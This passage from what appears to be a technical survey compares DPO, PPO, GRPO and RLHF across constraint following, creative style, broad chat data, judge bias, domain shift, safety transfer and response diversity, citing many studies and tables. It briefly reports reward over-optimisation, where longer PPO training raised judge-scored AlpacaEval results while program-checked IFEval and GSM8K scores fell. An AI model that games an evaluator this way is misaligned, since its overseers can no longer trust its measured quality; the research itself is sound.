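The starting model, with 4 billion parameters, met every constraint in 27.1% of test prompts. GRPO raised this to 56.4% when it rewarded only complete success and to 57.1% when it rewarded the fraction of constraints met. DPO's loss raised it to 61.0%. These are averages over three runs, which varied by less than the gap between the methods. There was no real difference on a second dataset of constraints, where DPO's loss reached 89.0% and GRPO reached 88.3% or 89.1%, depending on the reward.

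DPO leads partly because it can learn from partial successes. On prompts with five constraints, the starting model met all five only 3.7% of the time. At that rate, about three-quarters or more of groups of eight responses would contain no complete success, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups if it rewarded only complete success. DPO can still learn that meeting three constraints is better than meeting only two of those three. Rewarding the fraction of constraints met gives GRPO this information too, but it also ranks responses that meet different constraints, even though the checks give no reason to prefer either.

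When both methods used the same checks and fresh responses, DPO's loss did at least as well as GRPO on instructions, so GRPO's advantage in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment probably came mostly from its data. Fresh responses aren't always better, though. Li and colleagues' offline pairs used responses from a much larger model, DeepSeek v3.1, and DPO reached only 76.9 on IFEval when the Qwen model supplied its own responses instead.

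### Matters of taste

No program can check whether a report sounds warm or a joke is funny. People or a model must judge such targets, so reinforcement learning no longer has the error-free reward that helped it on constraints.

Two papers give reasons to expect comparisons to work well on targeted data. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that in creative writing it is easier to say which of two pieces is better than to score one, since a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed point of reference. *Index SLM Technical Report* finds that preference training helps most when people can tell good from bad but can't list the criteria. It also names length control as a success, so the benefit isn't limited to taste. Both arguments favor comparisons over absolute scores, but they don't favor DPO over RLHF, because a reward model can also learn from comparisons. *POLARIS* (2026) notes that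 learned reward models reduce the quality of a story to one number and become outdated as the policy's writing changes. It replaces the reward model with a strong language model that scores each story against a detailed rubric during GRPO.

Few studies directly compare the two methods on taste. *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization* (Liu, Agarwal and May, 2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to rewrite a text in another author's style without changing its meaning. One task was to imitate individual Reddit users, with only a few examples from each. The other used English essays by students from 11 native-language groups, and the model had to make, for example, an Arabic speaker's essay read like a Chinese speaker's. DPO and PPO both learned from the same style model's scores. The table gives a joint score for style and preserved meaning.

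| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual authors | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
| Native-language groups | 0.659 | 0.665 | 0.767 |

DPO did better on both tasks, and by a wide margin on the second. But each figure comes from a single run, and PPO barely changed the model in the second task, which could easily be another case of poor tuning. The same model supplied the reward and measured the style, so the scores mostly show which method raised the reward more, not whether a reader would notice the new style. The closest evidence on human judgements is still Rafailov and colleagues' comparison, in which people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, but it predates the PPO settings that Xu and colleagues published.

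A reward for style, like one for word count, can leave out other qualities the text needs. Liu and colleagues sometimes got models that wrote empty or very short texts when they rewarded style alone, and had to add a penalty on changes in length. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly added rewards for content and completeness when training models to write like particular novelists. Verifiable rewards for other skills can also weaken a style that the developer wants to keep. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that training with verifiable rewards favors styles that go well with correct reasoning and makes the model worse at playing a persona. Its remedy is to include many different personas in the training prompts.

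Data on taste is often scarce because each judgement takes a careful reader. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested DPO on sonnets with 65 to 325 preference pairs. DPO gained at most 0.28 points over supervised fine-tuning on a measure of overlap with real sonnets, where scores were around 42. The largest set, which did worst, had 325 pairs but only 65 prompts, so the model kept seeing the same prompts with slightly different rejected continuations. Overlap is a poor measure of a poem's quality, and a better measure might have shown larger gains. Still, a developer with a few dozen examples of a house style would probably do better to collect more prompts than to add rejected responses to the prompts they already have.

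## Which method does better on broad data?

RLHF on broad instructions began with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers trying earlier models in OpenAI's web interface. They kept at most 200 prompts per customer and tested the model only on prompts from customers who were absent from the training data. Labellers wrote the other prompts, since people rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Of the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset, 46% asked for text such as a story, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas.

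Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behavior. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. These results show that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together work well on broad data, but they don't compare RLHF with DPO, which appeared a year later.

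A dataset can cover many tasks and still miss the requests that matter. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks phrased as instructions. On customers' prompts, the T0 model beat the supervised baseline only 27% of the time and the FLAN model 30%, while InstructGPT beat it 73% of the time. Like the FLAN and T0 models, the baseline had no preference training, so its lead over them came from its demonstrations, which better matched what customers asked for.

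### DPO against PPO on the same data

Hamish Ivison and colleagues ran the fullest comparison on broad data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Every run in their main experiments started from Tülu 2, a supervised model with 13 billion parameters. They tested the results on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They first tried DPO on 14 preference datasets, including these:

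| Preference data for DPO | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
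| UltraFeedback, average of four criteria | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Dataset size mattered little. HelpSteer did as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the pairs, and half a million pairs scraped from the web barely changed the average score. Data from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots' answers and vote, improved instruction following but made safety much worse, which suggests that the volunteers often preferred more toxic answers. No dataset changed the factual knowledge score by more than a point.

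Ivison and colleagues then ran both methods on five of the datasets. They trained each reward model on the same pairs as the corresponding DPO model, and ran PPO on the prompts from those pairs.

| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Instruction following, DPO | Instruction following, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 49.7 |
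| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO in every comparison. Its mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant but small, and its lead on instruction following was only 0.1 points. PPO did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5).

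Some of these category averages depend on a single dataset. PPO's safety lead comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. Most of PPO's truthfulness deficit comes from Nectar, and PPO was more truthful than DPO with UltraFeedback. Only the coding lead held on all five datasets.

Raheja and Pochhi cite this study as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good. Its results point the other way, if anything. UltraFeedback was the best dataset, and PPO's lead there was 1.2 points, tied with Chatbot Arena for the largest of the five. A later run with Llama 3, at 8 billion parameters, also favored PPO, by 64.9 to 64.1 overall and by 56.0 to 50.4 on instruction following. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the reported scores are clear.)

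Raheja and Pochhi's conclusion that data matters more than the algorithm is better supported, although they compare an 8% gain from better data on instruction following and truthfulness with a 2.5% gain from PPO on mathematics. The overall averages make a fairer comparison. DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset, while switching to PPO added at most 1.2 points. Even without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, DPO's average varied by 4.8 points.

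### Bigger reward models and targeted prompts

RLHF gives a developer two more things to improve, the reward model and the prompts for the second stage. Ivison and colleagues tried improving both. Their larger reward model had 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. Using it to select the best of 16 responses from the starting model raised the average score on benchmarks with long answers by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. After PPO, though, the larger reward model raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

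Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of datasets raised its score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank pairs of responses correctly, from 61.0 to 79.8, yet the policy trained against it got slightly worse. So a developer can't choose a reward model for broad data by its ranking accuracy alone. In theory, a weak reward model can limit RLHF, but improving the reward model did little for general ability in this experiment.

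Ivison and colleagues first varied the unlabelled PPO prompts to improve mathematics alone, comparing GSM8K's own training questions, mathematical prompts from other datasets, and 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. Accuracy rose most, from 46% before PPO to 62%, when they used the GSM8K questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, both sets of mathematical prompts gave worse results than the UltraFeedback prompts, probably because that reward model couldn't judge mathematical answers reliably.

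Next they tried to improve the general model by adding mathematics and coding prompts to UltraFeedback's and sampling about 61,000 from the combined pool.

| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts | Average, UltraFeedback prompts | Average, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
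| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The overall average fell in all four cases, and even mathematics didn't reliably improve. The average fell much further with Llama 3, from 65.8 to 58.9. UltraFeedback's prompts were already varied, so the extra mathematics and code mostly displaced other tasks.

For the report-writing tool, this makes it worth trying to fit a reward model to the chat set and then run PPO only on prompts that ask for reports, provided the reward model judges reports well. The developer of the public chatbot has little reason to do the same.

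### What makes a broad dataset work

UltraFeedback's lead may come from how GPT-4 scored its responses, with a separate score for each criterion. Ivison and colleagues found that this scoring mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Yu Pan and colleagues emphasize the responses themselves, especially the chosen ones. These findings are compatible because better scoring makes the chosen responses better, even when the pool of responses is the same.

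Their theoretical argument starts from the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Let $\pi_c$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_r$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, the policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This holds even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a response makes up 12% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones. Its ratio is 1.2, so its weight is multiplied by 1.2 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 6.2 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the formula reduces to $\pi_c$, so the trained policy reproduces the chosen responses and can't be expected to write much better ones.

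To test this, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and had a reward model rank them from best to worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on different combinations of these responses.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 12.7 | 74.3 |
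| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 76.5 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 77.0 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 77.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 76.0 |
| Best, supervised fine-tuning | None | 35.8 | 74.1 |

Replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while replacing fairly good rejected responses with the worst ones added only 2.9. A second experiment kept the chosen responses identical to isolate the effect of the quality gap within each pair. Widening that gap added at most 1.4 points.

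DPO's gains may not all come from the comparisons it trains on. In the last row of the table, supervised fine-tuning on the best responses, without comparisons, came within a point of DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The comparisons did help on other tests. DPO raised the IFEval score, which supervised training left unchanged, and it scored 62.2 against 57.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

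*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports a similar pattern on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Supervised fine-tuning gave a Qwen model a 79% win rate against its original version, and DPO afterwards raised this to 82%. DPO without the supervised step gave a 47% win rate. It therefore makes sense for a developer with good chosen responses to train on them directly first, then measure how much DPO on the comparisons adds.

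Filtering is another way to raise quality. Djuhera and colleagues pooled five preference datasets to build a mixture called UltraMix. They kept a pair only if a judge model rated the prompt good or excellent, an independent reward model's ranking matched the label, and the chosen response scored reasonably well. Training on the remaining 170,000 pairs gave their Llama model an average of 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, barely above the 54.0 from the best single dataset, TuluDPO. IFEval and coding scores fell because the strict filter had removed too many useful examples.

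They then relaxed it. Adding 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs raised the average to 55.4, and adding another 3,000 pairs with information-seeking and reasoning prompts raised it to 56.0. The judge rated those 3,000 prompts as only average in quality, and they made up less than 2% of the final set. Yet they raised the average about as much as switching from DPO to PPO did in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, which used different benchmarks. The final mixture was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and had the best average on all eight models tested.

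Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, repaired weak prompts instead of discarding them. They argue that a vague instruction limits how good any response to it can be, so filtering the responses comes too late. For each of 32,000 UltraFeedback instructions, the model wrote two responses. If either scored below a threshold, GPT-4o identified faults in the instruction, such as missing information, and rewrote it. The model then responded again, for up to three rounds.

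DPO on the refined data gave Llama 3 a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 18.8%, up from 11.9% with the original data. Mistral's win rate rose less, from 13.0% to 14.6%. Human reviewers found that 88% of the rewritten instructions kept the original task. Filtering the same Llama data by reward lowered the win rate to 9.0%. Djuhera and colleagues had enough data to discard pairs because they drew on five datasets, while Lee and colleagues had one.

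Rewriting the whole chat set once would cost around $160, at the reported price of about $0.0026 per instruction. But a public chatbot's users will keep sending vague requests, so it would be sensible to leave some in the training data.

All of these data experiments used DPO or related methods, so they don't show whether RLHF would gain as much from better chosen responses. RLHF might gain less, since PPO isn't limited to the responses in the dataset.

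### Newer comparisons

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared three algorithms on varied requests from real chatbot users. GRPO did better than both PPO and a version of DPO that trains on newly generated responses. The models reasoned at length before answering, and all three algorithms used the same learned reward model. The result supports training with a reward model on broad prompts, but it provides little evidence about standard DPO, which trains on stored pairs.

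*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview, goes further and concludes that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most out of a model. It relies mainly on the familiar argument that a reward model can generalize to new responses. The argument is reasonable, but "necessary" seems too strong, since reinforcement learning led by an average of only 0.7 points in the best-controlled comparison on broad data.

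SimPO, which Raheja and Pochhi recommend to most developers, is an even less certain choice. On Lee and colleagues' original data, it beat DPO on every benchmark with Llama 3. With Mistral, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 16.8% to 13.0% after length control. But on Evol-Instruct, another set of varied requests, SimPO's win rate with Mistral was 12.4%, below both DPO's 31.0% and the 16.3% the model had before preference training. Model size may also matter. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that SimPO was the worst of five methods on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the best of five with a 7-billion-parameter one. Those models were trained only on mathematics, but the reversal suggests that a ranking found with one model may not hold for another.

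### How model judges distort the results

Researchers usually compare answers to broad requests by asking a strong language model which of two is better. These judges tend to favor longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. If PPO and DPO produce answers of different lengths, a comparison of their win rates will partly measure length.

AlpacaEval 2 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled version fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model being tested, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. It then recalculates the win rate with the effect of length set to zero. Suppose that, on a typical instruction, a model's quality contributes −0.4 to the log-odds of winning and its extra length contributes +0.8. The raw win rate is σ(0.4), or 60%. Removing the length term lowers it to σ(−0.4),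 or 40%.

Corrections of this size do occur. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of repeatedly generating and labelling new pairs for DPO, with these results after three rounds:

| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SPA, an existing pipeline | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| Iterative DPO with labels from a reward model | 11.8% | 19.9% |

The raw figures suggest that SPA is nearly twice as good, but the corrected ones put it less than 2 points ahead.

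Controlling for length doesn't remove a judge's other biases. A judge may also be biased toward bulleted lists, a confident tone or prose that resembles its own. AlpacaEval normally uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, so training on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels partly trains a model to match the judge's preferences. This inflates UltraFeedback's advantage over datasets with human labels, at least on AlpacaEval. It affects a comparison between DPO and PPO less, as long as both train on the same labels, but the method that fits those labels more aggressively could still gain an unfair advantage.

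In Ivison and colleagues' results, PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to win on the original AlpacaEval, but its lead for instruction following as a whole was only 0.1 points. The third benchmark in that category is IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow the constraints, so PPO must have been about 3 points worse on it. When the researchers trained with PPO for longer, AlpacaEval scores kept improving while IFEval and GSM8K scores fell. This looks like over-optimization, and a developer who tracked only AlpacaEval, where a model scores the responses, would have missed it.

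Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar split with GRPO. In their runs without added reasoning, a Llama model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 33.5 to 45.6, while its score on IFBench, another test scored by a program, fell from 23.5 to 21.1. That drop is about 7 prompts out of 300 and could be chance, but the large gain in chat didn't carry over to following precise constraints.

Leaving out ties can also exaggerate a difference. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue comparison, for example, it would turn PPO's lead of 42% to 30% into a 58% win rate. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* does exclude ties from its win rates. In that paper, a Gemma model trained with DPO but without the supervised step tied with the original model in 507 of 800 comparisons, so its 47% win rate rests on the other 293.

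## Does training on narrow data carry over to other instructions?

Narrow training data rarely covers everything users ask for. Users of the report-writing tool, for example, will set constraints and choose subjects that aren't in its formatting pairs. GRPO's lead over DPO in following checkable constraints shrank on IFBench, where the types of constraint were new to both models. In other experiments, which tested the same skill on different subject matter, neither method was consistently better.

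### From Reddit posts to news articles

The widest comparison comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training. Each experiment had a source domain with preference pairs and a target domain without them. The domain shifted from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, or from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence.

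The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred a summary from a Llama model fine-tuned only on Reddit data over a human-written one.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |

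The three methods' news scores are within 1.6 points of each other, and DPO's gap is larger because it did much better on Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues instead conclude from the gaps that offline methods such as DPO over-specialize in the source domain. But compared with the supervised model that all three started from, each gained 22 to 24 points on news. On Reddit, DPO gained 30 points, GRPO gained 3 and PPO lost 15. A developer who needs summaries of both would choose DPO.

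The gap also depends on the test, because each score depends on the quality of the human summaries in that domain. The base model already had a 29-point gap, close to DPO's.

Strangely, training with PPO on Reddit posts made the model worse at summarizing them and much better at summarizing news. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO's instability, which may have made the model forget what it had learned about Reddit, rather than to a general skill at summarizing. They also gave DPO a learning rate ten times that of PPO and GRPO. Suitable rates differ between algorithms, but a low one could explain why the PPO and GRPO runs gained so little on Reddit posts.

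With OLMo, the order of the gaps reversed. After training on Reddit data alone, DPO had a gap of −1.0 points, compared with 6.5 for PPO and 8.3 for GRPO. The picture changed again when the supervised stage included news articles with their human-written summaries. The preference pairs still came only from Reddit. These are the win rates on news:

| Model | Data for the supervised stage | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
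|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Reddit | 58.1 | 58.8 | 59.7 |
| Llama | Reddit and news | 68.5 | 60.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama | News | 56.8 | 63.1 | 60.1 |
| OLMo | Reddit and news | 66.9 | 55.9 | 42.9 |
| OLMo | News | 60.4 | 52.1 | 43.0 |

DPO's two OLMo runs in this table had the largest gaps of the three methods (20.9 and 30.6 points), yet they produced the best news summaries. A developer should therefore compare methods by their scores on the requests users will send, rather than by the gap. With Llama, mixing news into the supervised stage improved transfer, raising DPO's news score by 10 points without any new preference labels.

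### Earlier transfer tests

Rafailov and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test when they introduced DPO. They used models trained on Reddit summaries to summarize news articles, then had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26% at a temperature of 0, and 31% and 23% at 0.25. On Reddit posts, DPO had led by only 61% to 57%, so its lead grew in the new domain, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues call this initial evidence that DPO can generalize about as well as PPO. Their caution is appropriate because later work greatly improved PPO's settings.

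*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares PPO-based RLHF, supervised fine-tuning and best-of-16 sampling, all with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. On the same move from Reddit to news, RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning in both domains, but their performance dropped by similar amounts. The difference was clearer for general instructions, where RLHF's win rate fell much less than that of supervised fine-tuning when the test consisted of requests with several steps that build on each other. This is evidence that RLHF works well on unfamiliar instructions, but the comparison didn't include DPO, which might have done the same.

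### A smaller shift

Moving from engineering to cooking questions barely affected any method. A Llama model trained with DPO on engineering answers won 60.7% of comparisons on engineering and 61.5% on cooking. Several PPO and GRPO runs scored 6 to 8 points higher on cooking than on engineering, but the base model already scored 6.8 points higher on cooking, so these runs may just have kept that difference. Karouzos and colleagues instead take the higher cooking scores as a sign that exploration helps a model transfer what it learned between nearby domains.

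The judge may also have missed a failure to adapt to the cooking forum. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model gave an engineer-like explanation of how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalize answers that were too technical for a cooking forum, the DPO model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. They rescored only supervised and DPO models this way, so it is unknown whether PPO and GRPO have the same problem.

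### Creating data for the new domain

The largest gains came from making preference pairs for the target domain. Karouzos and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model respond to the target prompts, then used its responses as the chosen ones and the original human responses as the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the smaller Llama's DPO score on news from 58.1 to 78.5. GRPO reached 80.2 with a reward model trained on the same pairs, and supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries reached 83.4.

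Most of DPO's gain came from the subject of the data rather than the larger model's skill, since pairs made the same way from Reddit posts raised the news score only to 62.9. The method also needs relatively little data. With a tenth of the news pairs, DPO scored 77.1.

These win rates probably overstate the improvement. The pairs train a model to prefer a language model's summary to a human one, and the test then uses another language model to choose between the trained model's summary and a human one. GPT-5-nano chose the larger model's version in over 96% of a sample of 200 synthetic pairs. A developer should have people read some of the results before trusting such scores.

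### Why an implicit reward may transfer worse

A DPO policy defines an implicit reward, so researchers can test how well that reward ranks responses to unfamiliar prompts and compare it with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference pairs. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward model on one preference dataset at a time, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on that dataset and five others.

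On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of runs, or about half. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The difference was modest, averaging 3 percentage points and reaching 7 at most. For example, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on HH-RLHF ranked 70.8% of pairs from that dataset correctly with either kind of reward, but on the other datasets the explicit reward got 64.1% right and the implicit one 59.7%. The explicit reward also generalized better across a narrower shift, from Reddit summaries to news summaries. However, when the training data came from Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward did about 1 point better on two of the five datasets.

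Why would two rewards with the same training data and the same loss behave differently? According to Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens in a response. An explicit reward model reads the whole response, forms an internal vector $h$, and computes the score from it. If only the final scoring layer changes, a training step on a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ changes the score of another response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ in proportion to

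$$\langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r) \rangle$$

The tokens in $y'$ matter only through the vector that represents $y'$. Language models represent responses with similar meanings as similar vectors, so a reward model that learns to score "Yes" higher than "No" will also tend to score "Certainly" higher than "Never".

An implicit reward differs because it comes from token probabilities. Suppose that the internal vectors are fixed and training changes only the output vector of each token. A training step that favors "Yes" over "No" then raises the score of "Yes", lowers that of "No" and leaves the scores of "Certainly" and "Never" unchanged. The implicit rewards of "Certainly" and "Never" shift by the same amount, so the model never learns which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that with one-token responses, the implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however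 long training runs. With longer responses, raising the reward of one response can even lower that of another that uses different words in similar contexts.

Razin and colleagues found this reversal in a simple experiment. Four small models learned to prefer four statements of agreement to four statements of disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original statements perfectly. On reworded versions, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time.

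Realistic data gave a more mixed result. The table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
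| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

When trained on narrow data, the explicit reward transferred to a differently written dataset on the same subject, but the implicit reward didn't. Neither could reliably score chat or code when trained only on mathematics. This suggests that a reward model trained on the 5,000 formatting pairs would not work well on general chat.

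With broad training data, the implicit reward did almost 10 points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't have an explanation for this. Lin and colleagues found the opposite on a similar test, where their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, also trained on UltraFeedback, ranked 83.0% of reasoning pairs correctly with an explicit reward and 71.7% with an implicit one. So the explicit reward's advantage looks reliable when the wording changes, but not when the subject changes.

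Razin and colleagues found evidence against another popular explanation, that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because the same model must also write good responses. They used a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward, although the model couldn't produce a single correct route. The sample-size theorem gives a different reason why implicit rewards might be less accurate, but only under unusual assumptions.

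None of this proves that an RLHF policy transfers better than a DPO policy. The reward model isn't used once the finished model is answering users, so its accuracy on new prompts helps only if the policy trains on such prompts. The reward model that Kirk and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries ranked 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs correctly, which suggests that a developer could use a similar model to run PPO on unlabelled news articles. Standard DPO can't use unlabelled prompts this way.

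Likelihood displacement could also make DPO policies transfer badly. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that even the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily during training.

### Safety outside the training data

Karouzos and colleagues directly compared how safety training with DPO, PPO and GRPO carries over to a different kind of harm. They trained on pairs about cybercrime and tested the models on requests about violence and physical harm too. The score is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag. These are the results for OLMo when the supervised stage covered both kinds of harm but the preference pairs covered only cybercrime:

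| Training | Cybercrime | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.9 | 48.2 |
| PPO | 36.6 | 49.5 |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| DPO | 82.7 | 65.7 |

DPO again had the largest gap and the best score in both domains. PPO hardly changed the model, so its low score may reflect a failed run more than poor transfer. DPO's advantage seems specific to OLMo. With Llama, some DPO runs scored between 42 and 44, close to the 43.9 and 39.5 that GRPO reached after training only on cybercrime data.

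DPO did worse in another OLMo run. Supervised fine-tuning on safe responses from the larger Llama model brought the violence score to 95.6, but DPO on the matching pairs then lowered it to 63.1. GRPO with the same synthetic data reached 96.0. The drop after DPO resembles the earlier experiment in which DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe requests, though Karouzos and colleagues didn't check whether the cause was the same.

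Studies that tested only DPO suggest that safety training carries over unevenly. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to resist harmful prompts about demographic groups. The protection extended to a group missing from the training data, but less fully to an unseen type of attack that presents a harmful request as a logical argument. The share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 6% to 39%. Changing the order of the training data can also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted preference pairs by difficulty and updated the reference model during training, which cut harmful responses on unfamiliar data by 13.6 percentage points.

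All these experiments trained models on safety data. The developer of the report-writing tool faces a different risk, that training on formatting will weaken safety. Results on transfer between harms don't settle which method is safer in that case.

### Less varied responses

Preference training can also make a model's responses more alike. To measure this for RLHF, Kirk and colleagues had their models write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The PPO-trained model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike.

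Karouzos and colleagues ran the same kind of test on news articles. They measured variety in meaning as one minus the average similarity between a model's summaries of the same article, so higher numbers mean more variety.

| Training data for Llama | Supervised | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Reddit, with news in the supervised stage | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
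| Synthetic news pairs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

GRPO kept the most variety of the three preference methods each time, while the order of PPO and DPO changed. The data mattered at least as much as the method. After DPO on synthetic pairs, about 10% of summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The larger model used the template about as often, so the smaller model had learned it from the larger one. The judge didn't penalize this repetition, and the least varied models had some of the highest win rates.

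Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the problem to the objective that RLHF and DPO share. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another and the reference model finds the two equally likely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy gives the popular response odds of

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{1/\beta} = 4^{1/\beta}$$

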